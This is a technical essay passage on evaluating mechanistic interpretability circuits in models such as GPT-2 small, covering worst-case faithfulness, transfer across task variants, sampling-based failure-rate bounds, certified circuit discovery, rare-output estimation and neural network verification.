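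Six of the ten clean sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. When the researchers grouped their whole sample by object, the circuit did especially badly on these two at the highest percentiles, though it also did badly on some other objects and some combinations of object and place. They suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit become active only in romantic contexts, but they didn't test this. In a later experiment by Zhang and colleagues, changing the object to "snack" corrected many wrong names, which supports the more general idea that the object matters. The dataset has only eight objects, so the circuit's behaviour on any others is unknown.

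Seven of the docstring circuit's ten worst pairs have the same corrupted input, a function called "image" with parameters that include "key", "file" and "filename". In all seven, the circuit's top answer is "file", which isn't a parameter of the clean function. The researchers looked for a broader pattern behind the docstring failures but couldn't confirm one statistically.

The Greater-Than circuit's failures are milder and easier to explain. Its top answer matches the model's on all ten of its worst pairs. The worst clean input is "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", which has only five valid endings, 95 to 99. The corrupted inputs always have a year ending in 01, for which 98 endings are valid. If the model spread its probability evenly over the five endings and the circuit did so over all 98, the KL divergence would be ln(98/5), or about 3, which is more than half of the 5.31.

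### Which corrupted inputs are fair?

One objection is that this test is harsher than the ones the circuits were built to pass. The original datasets paired each clean input with a similar corrupted one. The two inputs had the same place and object for IOI, had the same event and century for Greater-Than, and differed only in parameter names for docstrings. In the basketball example, the place and object also changed, and nobody had claimed the circuit would work under those conditions.

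In reply, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso argue that the extra information they replaced isn't needed for the task and that all the inputs still follow the task's template. They point out that Wang and colleagues' explanation of the IOI circuit doesn't mention places or objects. The circuit's heads detect names, identify the repeated one and suppress it.

This is a good objection to the claim that the circuit is how GPT-2 small does the task, since changing a house to a garden in the signals from outside the circuit should then make little difference. It is less convincing against the narrower claim that the circuit works when the surrounding signals come from a similar sentence. In a contract, the two claims would correspond to different sets Z of permitted surroundings. Either set is legitimate, but the resulting guarantees are different.

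The researchers also repeated the experiment with the original pairing, again using a million pairs for each task.

| Circuit, original pairing | Mean KL | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The objection is right about the averages. The IOI mean is almost nine times lower than before. But the maximum is only 40% lower, so it is now 15 times the mean, up from about three times. If the model is certain of its answer, a KL divergence of 8.83 means the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 6,800.

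The IOI circuit also fails in a different way. In each of the ten worst pairs listed for the original pairing, it names the giver. For a sentence in which Stephen and Jacob have fun at a house and Jacob then gives a necklace, the model's answer is "Stephen", but the circuit makes "Jacob" nearly 700 times as probable as any other token. Seven of the ten sentences involve a kiss or a necklace. The worst pair on this list has a KL divergence of 7.07, not the table's 8.83, so the list and the table probably come from different samples.

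The figures for the original pairing are probably also more reliable. In the freely mixed experiment, the circuit and the model have the same top answer on two of the ten worst IOI pairs, yet the KL divergences for those pairs are 13.50 and 13.35. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so a circuit's top token always has a probability of at least 1 in 50,257. If the model is nearly certain of that token, the KL divergence can't be much above ln 50,257, about 10.8. Either the divergences or the listed answers must be wrong, and the first table may exaggerate the failures.

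Not every published circuit fails badly on its worst inputs. With the original pairing, the Greater-Than circuit's KL divergence never exceeded 0.60 in a million pairs, and its top answers were valid years even in the ten worst pairs.

### The same task in a different form

These experiments kept each task's template and varied the details. Rai and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on data-driven circuit discovery, changed the form of the task itself. They used four tasks:

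- IOI
- entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of the boxes
- addition
- sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names

They wrote 32 variants of these tasks, changing the number of people or boxes, the wording, or the kind of label. In one IOI variant, "Person X" and "Person Y" replace the names.

For each variant, they ran EAP-IG on 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of the model's edges as the circuit. They compared pairs of variants that differed in only one respect, using GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They tested whether a circuit transfers to another variant by comparing its faithfulness score on 200 new prompts of that variant with the score of the variant's own circuit. They counted a failure only when the shortfall exceeded the noise expected from a different sample of test prompts,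 typically about 0.06.

| Task | Transfers both ways | Transfers one way | Transfers neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only 43 of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. Circuits do not transfer between names and letters in either direction in any of the three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scores 0.56 on the letter prompts, compared with 0.83 for the letter circuit. The letter circuit scores 0.60 on names, compared with 0.73 for the name circuit.

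Some of the largest losses come from changing which box the question asks about. With eight boxes, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first box scores 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the circuit found on eighth-box questions scores 0.93 on them. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results list 0.80.) The eighth-box circuit scores 1.22 on first-box questions, so this pair counts as transferring one way.

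A score of 1.22 is not a close match, but the count treats it as a success because the test penalises only low scores. Qwen's circuit for lists of eight boxes scores 1.98 on lists of two and also passes. A contract that limits the absolute gap would reject a circuit that overshoots this much, so the count of 43 may be too generous.

The test can also be too strict. On questions about the third box, Qwen's eighth-box circuit scores 0.96 and the third-box circuit scores 1.08. The test counts this as a failure, even though 0.96 is closer to 1, and the pair is one of the seven that transfer in neither direction. Three more of the seven fail in one direction by no more than 0.02 beyond the noise threshold. The other three fail clearly in both directions: names and letters in GPT-2 small, names and letters in Llama, and the first and eighth boxes in Llama.

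The noise threshold covers variation in the test prompts but not in the circuit search. Rai and colleagues measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant's data have an overlap of only 0.58. The pairs that transfer neither way have a median overlap of 0.45, which is not much lower. Some of the failures may therefore come from an unstable search rather than from the model handling the variants differently.

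### Two tasks in one circuit

A faithfulness score can fail to reveal that a task needs several circuits. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two tasks in equal numbers and searching for a single circuit. In Llama, a circuit found on addition alone scores 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding. A circuit found on entity binding alone scores 0.60 on entity binding and 0.12 on addition. The circuit found on the mixture scores 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the specialised circuit for each task.

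The mixed circuit seems to be largely a combination of the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. Llama has roughly a million edges, so a circuit with 5% of them has about 50,000, which is plenty of room for two mechanisms.

The result depends on the search method. With EAP instead of EAP-IG, two of the nine task mixtures didn't show the effect. In one of them, again the mixture of addition and entity binding, the circuit scored 0.71 on addition but 0.08 on entity binding. The researchers therefore claim only that a search can merge separate mechanisms without this showing in the score.

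### Templates that use different edges

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (June 2026) describes an experiment on single prompts instead of whole variants. The researchers took 1,000 prompts from one task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. They ranked the edges with a refined version of EAP-IG and used a circuit size at which the average score was within 0.2 of a perfect match. They then measured the overlap between every pair of circuits.

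The clearest result was for subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model must continue a phrase such as "The books on the table" with a plural verb. The templates split into two groups whose circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no edges across groups. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and Greater-Than, and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

The templates may differ in more than wording. In "The keys next to the cabinet", the next verb has to agree with the first noun, while in "The keys that the guard", it has to agree with the second. Both can be called subject-verb agreement, but the model has to use information from a different position in each, which could account for some of the split.

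Low overlap also doesn't show that the circuits would fail on each other's prompts. Different edges can carry similar information, and a circuit found on a single prompt is more sensitive to chance than one found on hundreds. The study includes one example of such a failure, which isn't enough to tell how often they happen. The researchers took a circuit that encouraged plural verbs on one prompt and used it to intervene on another, where the model then favoured singular verbs.

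They also asked whether training models to have mostly zero weights would make them use one circuit for all templates. They tested the models from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* on two Python tasks: closing a string with the right quotation mark, and predicting what follows "else" (a colon and a line break) or "elif" (some other token). As the number of nonzero weights fell, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks, by a comparable amount. The sparser models may just be reusing the same few components for many purposes, and the researchers couldn't tell whether any of the extra overlap came from the template circuits merging.

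They conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because unlimited templates can express the task. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to explain or control how a model handles a whole task, but less of a problem for a contract, which only has to cover the templates it lists.

### Prompts that the model gets wrong

The model rarely makes errors on the IOI task, and the published circuit fails to reproduce most of them. In their September 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues studied these errors and also the docstring task, where the model chose the wrong parameter on 3,536 of 10,000 test prompts. Under mean ablation, the published docstring circuit gives the same answer as the model on 77.1% of the prompts the model gets right and on 35.8% of those it gets wrong.

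The gap between errors and correct answers doesn't appear in every circuit. A 500-edge docstring circuit found with EAP-IG matches 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its correct answers, so it disagrees with the model on roughly a third of all prompts.

Zhang and colleagues also tried giving the model's errors more weight in the circuit search. In an IOI experiment with ACDC, they raised it to half of the total. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. Out of 1,000 ordinary IOI prompts, GPT-2 small gets about nine wrong. The new circuit would match two or three more of those nine but lose agreement on about 76 of the others. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers.

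Adding particular heads worked better, raising agreement on IOI errors to 75.1%. To check that the choice of heads mattered, the researchers built random extensions with the same structure. These reproduced between 17.3% and 41.3% of the errors, with a median of 29.3%, so adding almost any heads helps a little. Raising the logit of the repeated name by a fixed amount reproduced 20.4% of the errors at the same agreement on correct answers.

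The added heads change the circuit in at least two ways. Some pass on information about the object, which weakens the signal that normally stops later heads from copying the giver's name. Transferring only the change in that signal to the original circuit reproduced 120 of the model's 137 newly matched errors. Others, in the first layer, change how the right name is represented, which makes the heads that should copy it less likely to attend to it. Transferring only that change reproduced 35 of the 137.

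Even with these additions, the circuit doesn't work on all of IOI. It misses a quarter of the errors. On a further 5,200 new prompts, its agreement on correct answers was 0.85 percentage points below the original circuit's, which exceeds the 0.5-point limit the researchers set when they built the expanded circuit.

### Writing a precondition

A precondition must let someone decide whether the contract covers a given prompt, and the task name "indirect object identification" (IOI) is too vague for that. A precondition for IOI would have to specify the allowed templates, the order of the names, the names and objects that can appear, and whether letters can replace names. It would also have to specify which corrupted inputs can supply the surrounding signals, since changing that rule alone reduced the IOI circuit's mean KL divergence from 5.15 to 0.59.

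One way to write a narrower precondition is to exclude the inputs on which the circuit is known to fail, but this may not lower the worst-case divergence much. Excluding kisses and necklaces would remove six of the ten worst IOI pairs in the freely mixed experiment, but the maximum wouldn't change because the worst pair involves a basketball. With the original pairing, the largest KL divergence on the list would fall only from 7.07 to 6.37. Anyone who excludes an object after seeing the results also needs new inputs to check that the circuit doesn't fail on the rest of the domain.

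Excluding the prompts that the model gets wrong would remove many of the failures that Zhang and colleagues found. But checking whether the model gets a prompt right means running the full model on it, which already gives the model's answer. The exclusion is useful only if someone can replace it with a description of the prompts themselves, such as "the object is not a bone".

A task may also need several circuits, each with its own precondition. For circuits C₁ to C_K, the claim becomes

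for each k, for all x in A_k and all z in Z_k: |m(C_k, x, z) − m(M, x)| ≤ δ_k

For IOI in GPT-2 small, A₁ could contain sentences with ordinary names and A₂ sentences with "Person X" and "Person Y". Each circuit can have its own tolerance. Both guarantees apply to a prompt in both sets, and neither applies to a prompt outside both.

A single circuit that merges two mechanisms could also satisfy a contract over A₁ and A₂ together. The merging that Rai and colleagues describe is a problem for explaining the task with one algorithm, but it doesn't make an input-output guarantee false. The merged circuit is larger, though, which probably makes it harder to understand and verify.

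Rai and colleagues propose choosing the separate domains by grouping prompts before searching for circuits. Their method scores how much each edge matters for each prompt, groups prompts with similar scores, and finds one circuit for each group. On the seven pairs of variants that transfer neither way, all of the IOI prompts and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding prompts landed in groups dominated by a single variant, compared with 50% for random groups. However, the researchers had specified the number of groups, and on pairs that transferred in one or both directions, the method's circuits were not consistently better separated than circuits from random groups.

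A group found this way is a list of prompts with similar edge scores, and it may not correspond to anything a person can describe. The researchers leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group, which a precondition has to do.

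## What guarantee can sampling give?

A researcher who can't check every input can still offer a probabilistic contract, which allows failures as long as they are rare. To support one with random samples, the researcher has to fix four things before running the test:

- the distribution P that supplies the inputs x and the surrounding signals z
- the tolerance δ for each input
- the largest acceptable failure rate p
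- the confidence, written 1 − α

The contract then claims, for x and z drawn from P, that

Pr( |m(C, x, z) − m(M, x)| > δ ) ≤ p

The failure rate p is the share of future inputs on which the circuit may miss the tolerance, and α is the chance that an unlucky sample leads the researcher to accept a circuit whose true failure rate is above p.

A sampling contract depends on the distribution as well as the tolerance. Suppose an IOI circuit misses its tolerance on 1% of sentences about necklaces and on no others. If the generator picks one of eight objects at random, the failure rate is about 0.13%. If half of a user's sentences mention necklaces, the rate is 0.5%. The contracts differ because the same possible sentences occur with different frequencies.

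### No failures in n samples

Suppose the circuit's true failure rate is p. One random input passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent inputs all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If p is larger than ln(1/α)/n, this probability is below α. So after n samples without a failure, the researcher can state with confidence 1 − α that

p ≤ ln(1/α) / n

For 95% confidence, ln(1/α) is ln 20, or about 3. If none of 1,000 samples fails, the failure rate is therefore at most about 0.3%.

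Raising the confidence level takes far fewer extra samples than lowering the bound on the failure rate. If 1,000 samples contain no failures, the bound is 0.3% at 95% confidence and 0.69% at 99.9% confidence, so cutting the risk of a wrong verdict by a factor of 50 only slightly more than doubles the bound. Lowering the bound to one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million samples with no failures. A bound of 0.3% still allows up to 3,000 failures in every million prompts.

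A sample with some failures still bounds the failure rate, but more loosely. With one failure in 1,000, the exact binomial upper bound is 0.47% at 95% confidence, and with ten it is about 1.7%.

All of this requires independent samples, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso counted their million freely mixed pairs of inputs as only 1,000 samples.

### Choosing the failure rate and measuring the tolerance

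The zero-failure bound takes a chosen tolerance and gives a failure rate. A researcher who doesn't know what tolerance a circuit can meet may prefer to choose the failure rate and estimate the tolerance from the data. For a failure rate of 1%, that tolerance is the 99th percentile of the error, the value that the error doesn't exceed on 99% of inputs.

The 99th percentile of a sample may be lower than the true one, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso add a safety margin ε. To bound the q-th percentile (with q written as a fraction), they sort the n sampled errors and take the one at position ⌈(q + ε)n⌉, counting from the smallest. This value is too low only if at least that many samples fall below the true percentile. Each sample does so with probability q, independently of the others, so the binomial distribution gives the exact chance:

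Pr(the bound is valid) = Pr( Y ≤ ⌈(q + ε)n⌉ − 1 ), where Y is binomial with n trials and probability q

The formula assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. Some of the sample sizes they calculate from it are:

| Percentile to bound | Confidence | Margin ε | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 95% | 0.04 | 59 |
| 95th | 95% | 0.01 | 1,282 |
| 99th | 95% | 0.005 | 1,049 |
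| 99th | 99% | 0.005 | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.9% | 0.0005 | 31,236 |

The row with 59 samples is the zero-failure bound in another form, since position ⌈0.99 × 59⌉ is the 59th, the largest error in the sample. In the row with 1,049 samples, the bound is the sixth-largest error. The largest error among 299 samples would also bound the 99th percentile at 95% confidence, but a single unusual input can make that error very large. The extra samples give a bound that is usually closer to the true percentile.

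They also give a simpler formula, in which the chance of a valid bound is at least 1 − e^(−2nε²). For the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005, this formula requires 59,915 samples, while the exact calculation requires 1,049.

The 1,000 samples in the main experiment give 93.4% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005. The test of the original pairing uses a million independently drawn pairs, so the theorem applies directly. The IOI circuit's KL divergence is at most 5.34 on at least 99.9% of such pairs, with confidence very close to 100%. The same sample contains a divergence of 8.83, which this contract permits.

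### Why an average is harder to bound

Sampling can bound a failure rate because each input adds at most one failure to the count. It can't bound the mean KL divergence unless there is a known limit on how large the divergence can be, because a few inputs that the sample missed could raise the mean by any amount. For example, if 1,000 sampled inputs all have a divergence of exactly zero, up to 0.3% of inputs could still have a nonzero divergence without the sample being likely to reveal it. A divergence of 50 on those inputs would add 0.15 to the true mean, and a divergence of 5,000 would add 15.

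If a researcher can prove that no divergence exceeds some ceiling B, sampling can bound the mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a common tool, adds B × √(ln(1/α)/(2n)) to the sample average to give an upper bound with confidence 1 − α. With B = 50, n = 1,000 and 95% confidence, it adds about 1.9, even if every sampled divergence is zero. Sharper inequalities exist, but none can guarantee a mean below about 0.15 here, because the sample might have missed rare inputs with large divergences.

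A bound on the failure rate also gives a bound on the mean. If at most a share p of inputs have an error above δ, and none has an error above B, the mean error is at most δ + pB. Another option is to cap every error at some value, such as 10, before averaging. The capped average is easy to bound, but that bound doesn't limit how far the worst errors exceed the cap.

### Fresh data and the number of candidates

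The zero-failure bound assumes that the researcher chose the circuit before seeing the test samples. Suppose a search produces 10,000 candidate circuits, each with a true failure rate of 0.5%. Each has about a 0.7% chance of passing a test of 1,000 samples, so about 67 will probably pass. If the researcher picks any of these and claims a failure rate of at most 0.3%, the claim is false.

The simplest remedy is to test the final circuit once on a separate set of inputs that played no part in the search. If the circuit fails and the researcher uses those failures to repair it, the set is no longer an independent test. Building worst-case errors into circuit discovery, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest, may well produce better circuits, but the inputs that guided the search can't also be used to certify its result.

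The other remedy is to pay for the reuse with a union bound. If there are K possible circuits, the chance that at least one bad circuit passes is at most the sum of their individual chances. Testing each circuit at α/K instead of α keeps that sum below α, and the bound becomes

p ≤ ln(K/α) / n

For 10,000 candidates and 1,000 clean samples, this gives about 1.2% instead of 0.3%. The cost is modest because K appears inside a logarithm.

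The required sample size is no longer modest if the search has used the test data, because K must then count every circuit the search could return. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) counts 32,491 candidate edges in GPT-2 small. Any subset of these could be the circuit, so K is 2^32,491. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1% would then take about 2.25 million samples without a failure. If the search can only return circuits with exactly 1% of the edges, it would take about 180,000. A single circuit tested on fresh data needs 299.

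### Hypothesis tests for circuits

The zero-failure bound is a simple hypothesis test. The researcher assumes that the failure rate is above p and accepts the circuit only if the data make this implausible. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) presents a set of tests for circuits, but some of them start from the opposite assumption.

They tested six circuits: IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion, an induction circuit and two circuits in compiled transformers like those Miller and colleagues studied. An induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". They ran three strict tests on each circuit.

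- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each score higher than the other about half the time. The test tolerates anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers added to it. They divide α by the number of edges tested, which is the union bound again.

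Both compiled circuits passed all three tests. The induction circuit passed independence and minimality, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the Greater-Than circuit's edges and about 20% of the IOI circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test is unsuitable for a contract because it measures how often the circuit scores higher than the model, not how far apart their scores are. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.001 below the model's fails the test because it never scores higher, although it would meet almost any tolerance. A circuit whose logit difference is 4 above the model's on half the prompts and 4 below on the other half passes.

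The equivalence and independence tests also assume that the circuit is good until the data show otherwise. A few prompts rarely provide enough evidence to reject a bad circuit, so a smaller test is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a bad circuit. In the zero-failure test, by contrast, fewer samples always give a weaker bound.

Two looser tests compare the circuit with random circuits. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The researchers drew 100 random circuits for each comparison, so a circuit has to beat at least 96 of them to pass at the 5% significance level. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits beat random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges. This is good evidence that the circuits contain important components, but it doesn't limit the gap between circuit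 and model, because a random circuit can be very unfaithful.

The partial-necessity test compares the damage from removing the circuit with that from removing random edges. Removing each of the four circuits from trained models did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from the rest of the network. But when signals from corrupted prompts replaced the removed ones, removing the whole model did less damage than removing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit. This didn't happen under zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

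### Certifying the search

Later work has applied statistics to the procedure that finds circuits. A 2025 study by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, cited by Anani and colleagues, treats circuit discovery as statistical estimation. It found that EAP-IG's circuits change markedly when the prompts are paraphrased. *Certified Circuits* (ICML 2026) aims to remove the parts of a circuit that depend on such changes.

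The method works with any search algorithm and has five steps:

1. Delete each example in the dataset at random, with probability p_del.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times (1,000 in the experiments), counting each run as a vote for or against each component.
4. Certify a component as "in" if, with high confidence, its true share of votes is above a threshold τ, and as "out" if the share of votes against it is.
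5. Abstain on all other components and leave them out of the circuit.

An initial batch of runs determines whether to test a component as "in" or "out", and a fresh batch supplies the votes, so the test doesn't reuse data. A union bound covers all components at once. For the 3,840 candidate channels in ResNet-101, an image classifier, the union bound roughly doubles the number of runs needed.

The votes give a guarantee about edited datasets because random deletion often removes the edits. Suppose someone adds, removes or replaces r examples, and apply the same random deletions to the old and new datasets. With probability p_del^r, the deletions remove every changed example. The two remaining datasets are then identical, and so are the circuits found on them. The edits can therefore reduce a component's share of votes by at most 1 − p_del^r. A component that had more than τ keeps its majority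 as long as

τ − (1 − p_del^r) ≥ 1/2

Solving for r gives the certified radius, the number of edits that the guarantee covers:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p_del⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p_del = 0.9, this is ⌊5.67⌋ = 5. After five edits, the share could fall from 0.95 to about 0.54, which is still a majority. After six, it could fall to 0.48.

The paper describes the certified circuit as provably unchanged within this radius, but its proof shows only that the majority vote stays the same. A component whose share falls to 54% keeps its majority but no longer reaches the threshold, so a second run of the procedure would abstain on it. A component with 94% of the votes might also reach 96% on the edited dataset and enter the circuit.

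The image experiment used ResNet-101 and 50 images for each of 100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes. The goal was to find one circuit per class, with all channels outside it set to zero. At their best sizes, the certified circuits kept 34% of the channels and classified 95% of the images correctly, while circuits from the ordinary search kept 70% and classified 83% correctly. The full model classified 78% correctly. All three accuracies were measured on the images used in the search. The certified radius was 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one of a class's 50 images.

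The guarantee also doesn't involve the model's outputs. A search that always returned the same useless circuit would get unanimous votes and a perfect certificate. A certified circuit can therefore be stable without being faithful to the model. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that fool standard classifiers, the certified circuits classified 94% of the images correctly and the full model 7%. The circuits and the model therefore disagree on at least 87% of the images, so a contract that required a circuit to match the model's answers would reject these circuits.

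The accuracy measure probably overstates how good the circuits are. Each circuit is tested only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that classified every image as a crocodile would score 100%. Removing channels that support other classes can raise this score without making the circuit better at recognising crocodiles.

In GPT-2 small, the certified circuits matched EAP-IG's perfect accuracy on ordinary prompts while using 12.9% of the edges instead of 30% for IOI, and 1% instead of 4% for Greater-Than. The researchers tuned τ and p_del for each task and reported the most accurate configuration, so the accuracies may be slightly too high.

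The radii for language, between 8 and 59, are much larger than those for images because the deletion rate p_del is as high as 0.99. The researchers generated 100 training prompts per task, so at a rate of 0.99 a sample keeps only one prompt on average and is empty about 37% of the time. If the search returned no edges for an empty sample, no edge could get more than about 63% of the votes, so none could pass the thresholds of 0.85 to 0.95 used in the experiments. The large radii therefore depend on how the procedure treats empty samples, and they may reflect those samples more than any stability in the circuits.

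The procedure takes little compute for ResNet-101 because the researchers score each image once and reuse the scores. A thousand votes took 2.4 seconds, versus 1 second for a single ordinary search. A researcher could then test the resulting circuit against the model on fresh inputs to get a separate probabilistic contract about faithfulness.

### Why sampling cannot cheaply cover every input

A probabilistic contract becomes a claim about every input only if the allowed failure rate is lower than the probability of the rarest input. Suppose there are N equally likely inputs and the circuit fails on exactly one of them. Each random sample misses it with probability 1 − 1/N, so n samples all miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)ⁿ, or about e^(−n/N). To push this below α, the researcher needs about

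n = N × ln(1/α)

samples. At 95% confidence that is about 3N, three times as many as it would take to check all N inputs, because random sampling keeps drawing inputs it has already drawn. Sampling without repetition helps only a little. The researcher would still have to check 95% of the list to have a 95% chance of finding the failure.

Mueller and colleagues' arithmetic task has about 75,000 questions. If a circuit fails on only one of them, about 225,000 random runs give a 95% chance of finding that failure. Checking every question once takes about 75,000 runs and is certain to find it.

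Sampling has the advantage over checking every input when the list is very long and the researcher can accept some failures. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% takes 299 clean samples, however large N is. Resampling quickly makes the list longer. If every arithmetic question can supply the replacement signals for every other, there are about 5.6 billion pairs to check instead of 75,000 questions. Checking every input is infeasible for free text, since GPT-2 small's vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 20 tokens.

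### Estimating very rare failures

A wide range of failure rates are too low for ordinary sampling to detect but still matter for a system with many users. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate probabilities in this range without drawing billions of samples.

They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or tokens from Python code. For each combination, they picked 256 tokens that the model rarely ranks first, with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To establish the true probabilities, they ran the model on 2³² inputs, about 4.3 billion. Each estimation method had a budget of 2¹⁶ model calls, or 65,536. With that budget, ordinary sampling would usually produce no examples of even the most common of these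 tokens.

Importance sampling changes the distribution of inputs so that the rare output becomes common, then corrects for the change. If an input has a probability of one in a million under the original distribution and one in 100 under the new one, each appearance counts as 1/10,000 of an occurrence. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to find tokens that raise the target's logit and made those tokens more likely. The estimate is correct on average, but if the method finds no inputs that trigger the output, it returns zero, which is not evidence that no such inputs exist.

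Their other approach, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find a triggering input. In the version that worked better, they recorded the model's final activations on random inputs and split each one into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample. They combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones, and counted how many would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

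Importance sampling was more accurate in these experiments. But Wu and Hilton note that it would be useless on a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, though the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A rare failure that needs a hidden trigger could be similarly hard to find.

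*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reuses the same models and data with a method that approaches the rare event in stages. A probability of one in a million can be broken into six steps, each with a probability of one in ten. The method starts with typical activations and keeps those closest to producing the target token. It then generates new activations near those and repeats the process until the target token ranks first. The estimate is the product of the steps' probabilities.

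This method was more accurate than recombination at all three model sizes when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates were penalized heavily, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate. Overestimating is the safer error for an upper bound on a failure rate, but neither method guarantees that its estimate is above the true value. The errors also varied between target tokens, with spreads equivalent to factors of roughly 4 to more than 1,000. The reference values are uncertain for the rarest tokens. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so the standard error of its reference value is about 48%.

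All these estimates depend on the input distribution. In both studies, the tokens of an input were independent of each other, unlike the words of a real prompt, and the rare output was always a single token. Methods that work on activations have a further problem, because an activation that produces the rare output may not correspond to any text. Parulekar and Liu say that their method estimates risk empirically and doesn't formally certify safety.

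Parulekar and Liu also describe related work on more realistic outputs. Angell and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model's sampled answers to a fixed question are harmful. They steer the model towards unsafe answers and then correct for the steering, as in importance sampling. Jones and colleagues (2025) use the largest risks in a small set of test queries to forecast the largest risk across a much bigger deployment. Both methods rely on samples from the model, but Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare outputs without sampling, by calculating how distributions change from layer to layer. Their study covers wide networks with random weights and Gaussian inputs, which are much easier to analyse than a trained transformer.

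Wu and Hilton's definition of a rare event covers any yes-or-no property of a model's output. If a circuit and the full model are treated as one combined network, the event could be a gap larger than δ between their outputs. Importance sampling would then search for inputs that produce such a gap, and any it found would disprove a worst-case contract with tolerance δ.

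## Can a verifier prove a circuit faithful throughout a region of inputs?

A neural network verifier can sometimes prove that a circuit stays within a tolerance of the full model for every input in a region, such as all the images that differ slightly from one photograph. Sampling can show that a circuit rarely exceeds the tolerance, but it can't rule out a failure somewhere among infinitely many inputs. The user gives the verifier a network, a region of inputs and a property of the outputs, and it returns a proof that the property holds throughout the region, an input that violates the property, or no verdict. Hadad and colleagues used a verifier to find circuits in image networks that provably stay within a tolerance of the full model.

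### Bounds and case splitting

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a tiny network computes ReLU(x) in two separate units and subtracts one result from the other. The output is always zero, but a verifier has to use the network's structure to prove, for example, that the output stays within 0.1 of zero for every x from −1 to 1.

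The simplest method, interval bound propagation, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit can take, layer by layer. Both units lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their difference between −1 and 1. This bound is correct but far too loose, because it allows one unit to be 1 while the other is 0, which can't happen when both receive the same x.

Linear bound propagation keeps some of this information by bounding each unit with straight lines in x instead of fixed numbers. For x from −1 to 1, ReLU(x) lies below the line (x + 1)/2 and above the line x/2. The difference between the two units is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2, which is 0.5 for every x, and at least −0.5 by the same argument. Other lower lines are possible, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier Hadad and colleagues used, tunes such choices by gradient ascent. In this example, no choice gives a better bound than 0.5.

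The verifier then splits the region into two cases. If x is at least 0, both units equal x, so their difference is 0. If x is at most 0, both units are 0, and so is their difference. The two cases cover the whole region, so the proof is complete. This strategy is called branch and bound.

Only some units need splitting. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026), which is about choosing which ones to split, calls a ReLU unit active if its input is positive throughout the region and inactive if its input is never positive. Either way, the unit follows a single straight line, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate it. The remaining units are unstable. A network with 20 unstable units could need as many as 2²⁰ cases, about a million, although good bounds usually settle most of them early. Verifiers can also split the input region into smaller boxes, where the lines fit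 more tightly.

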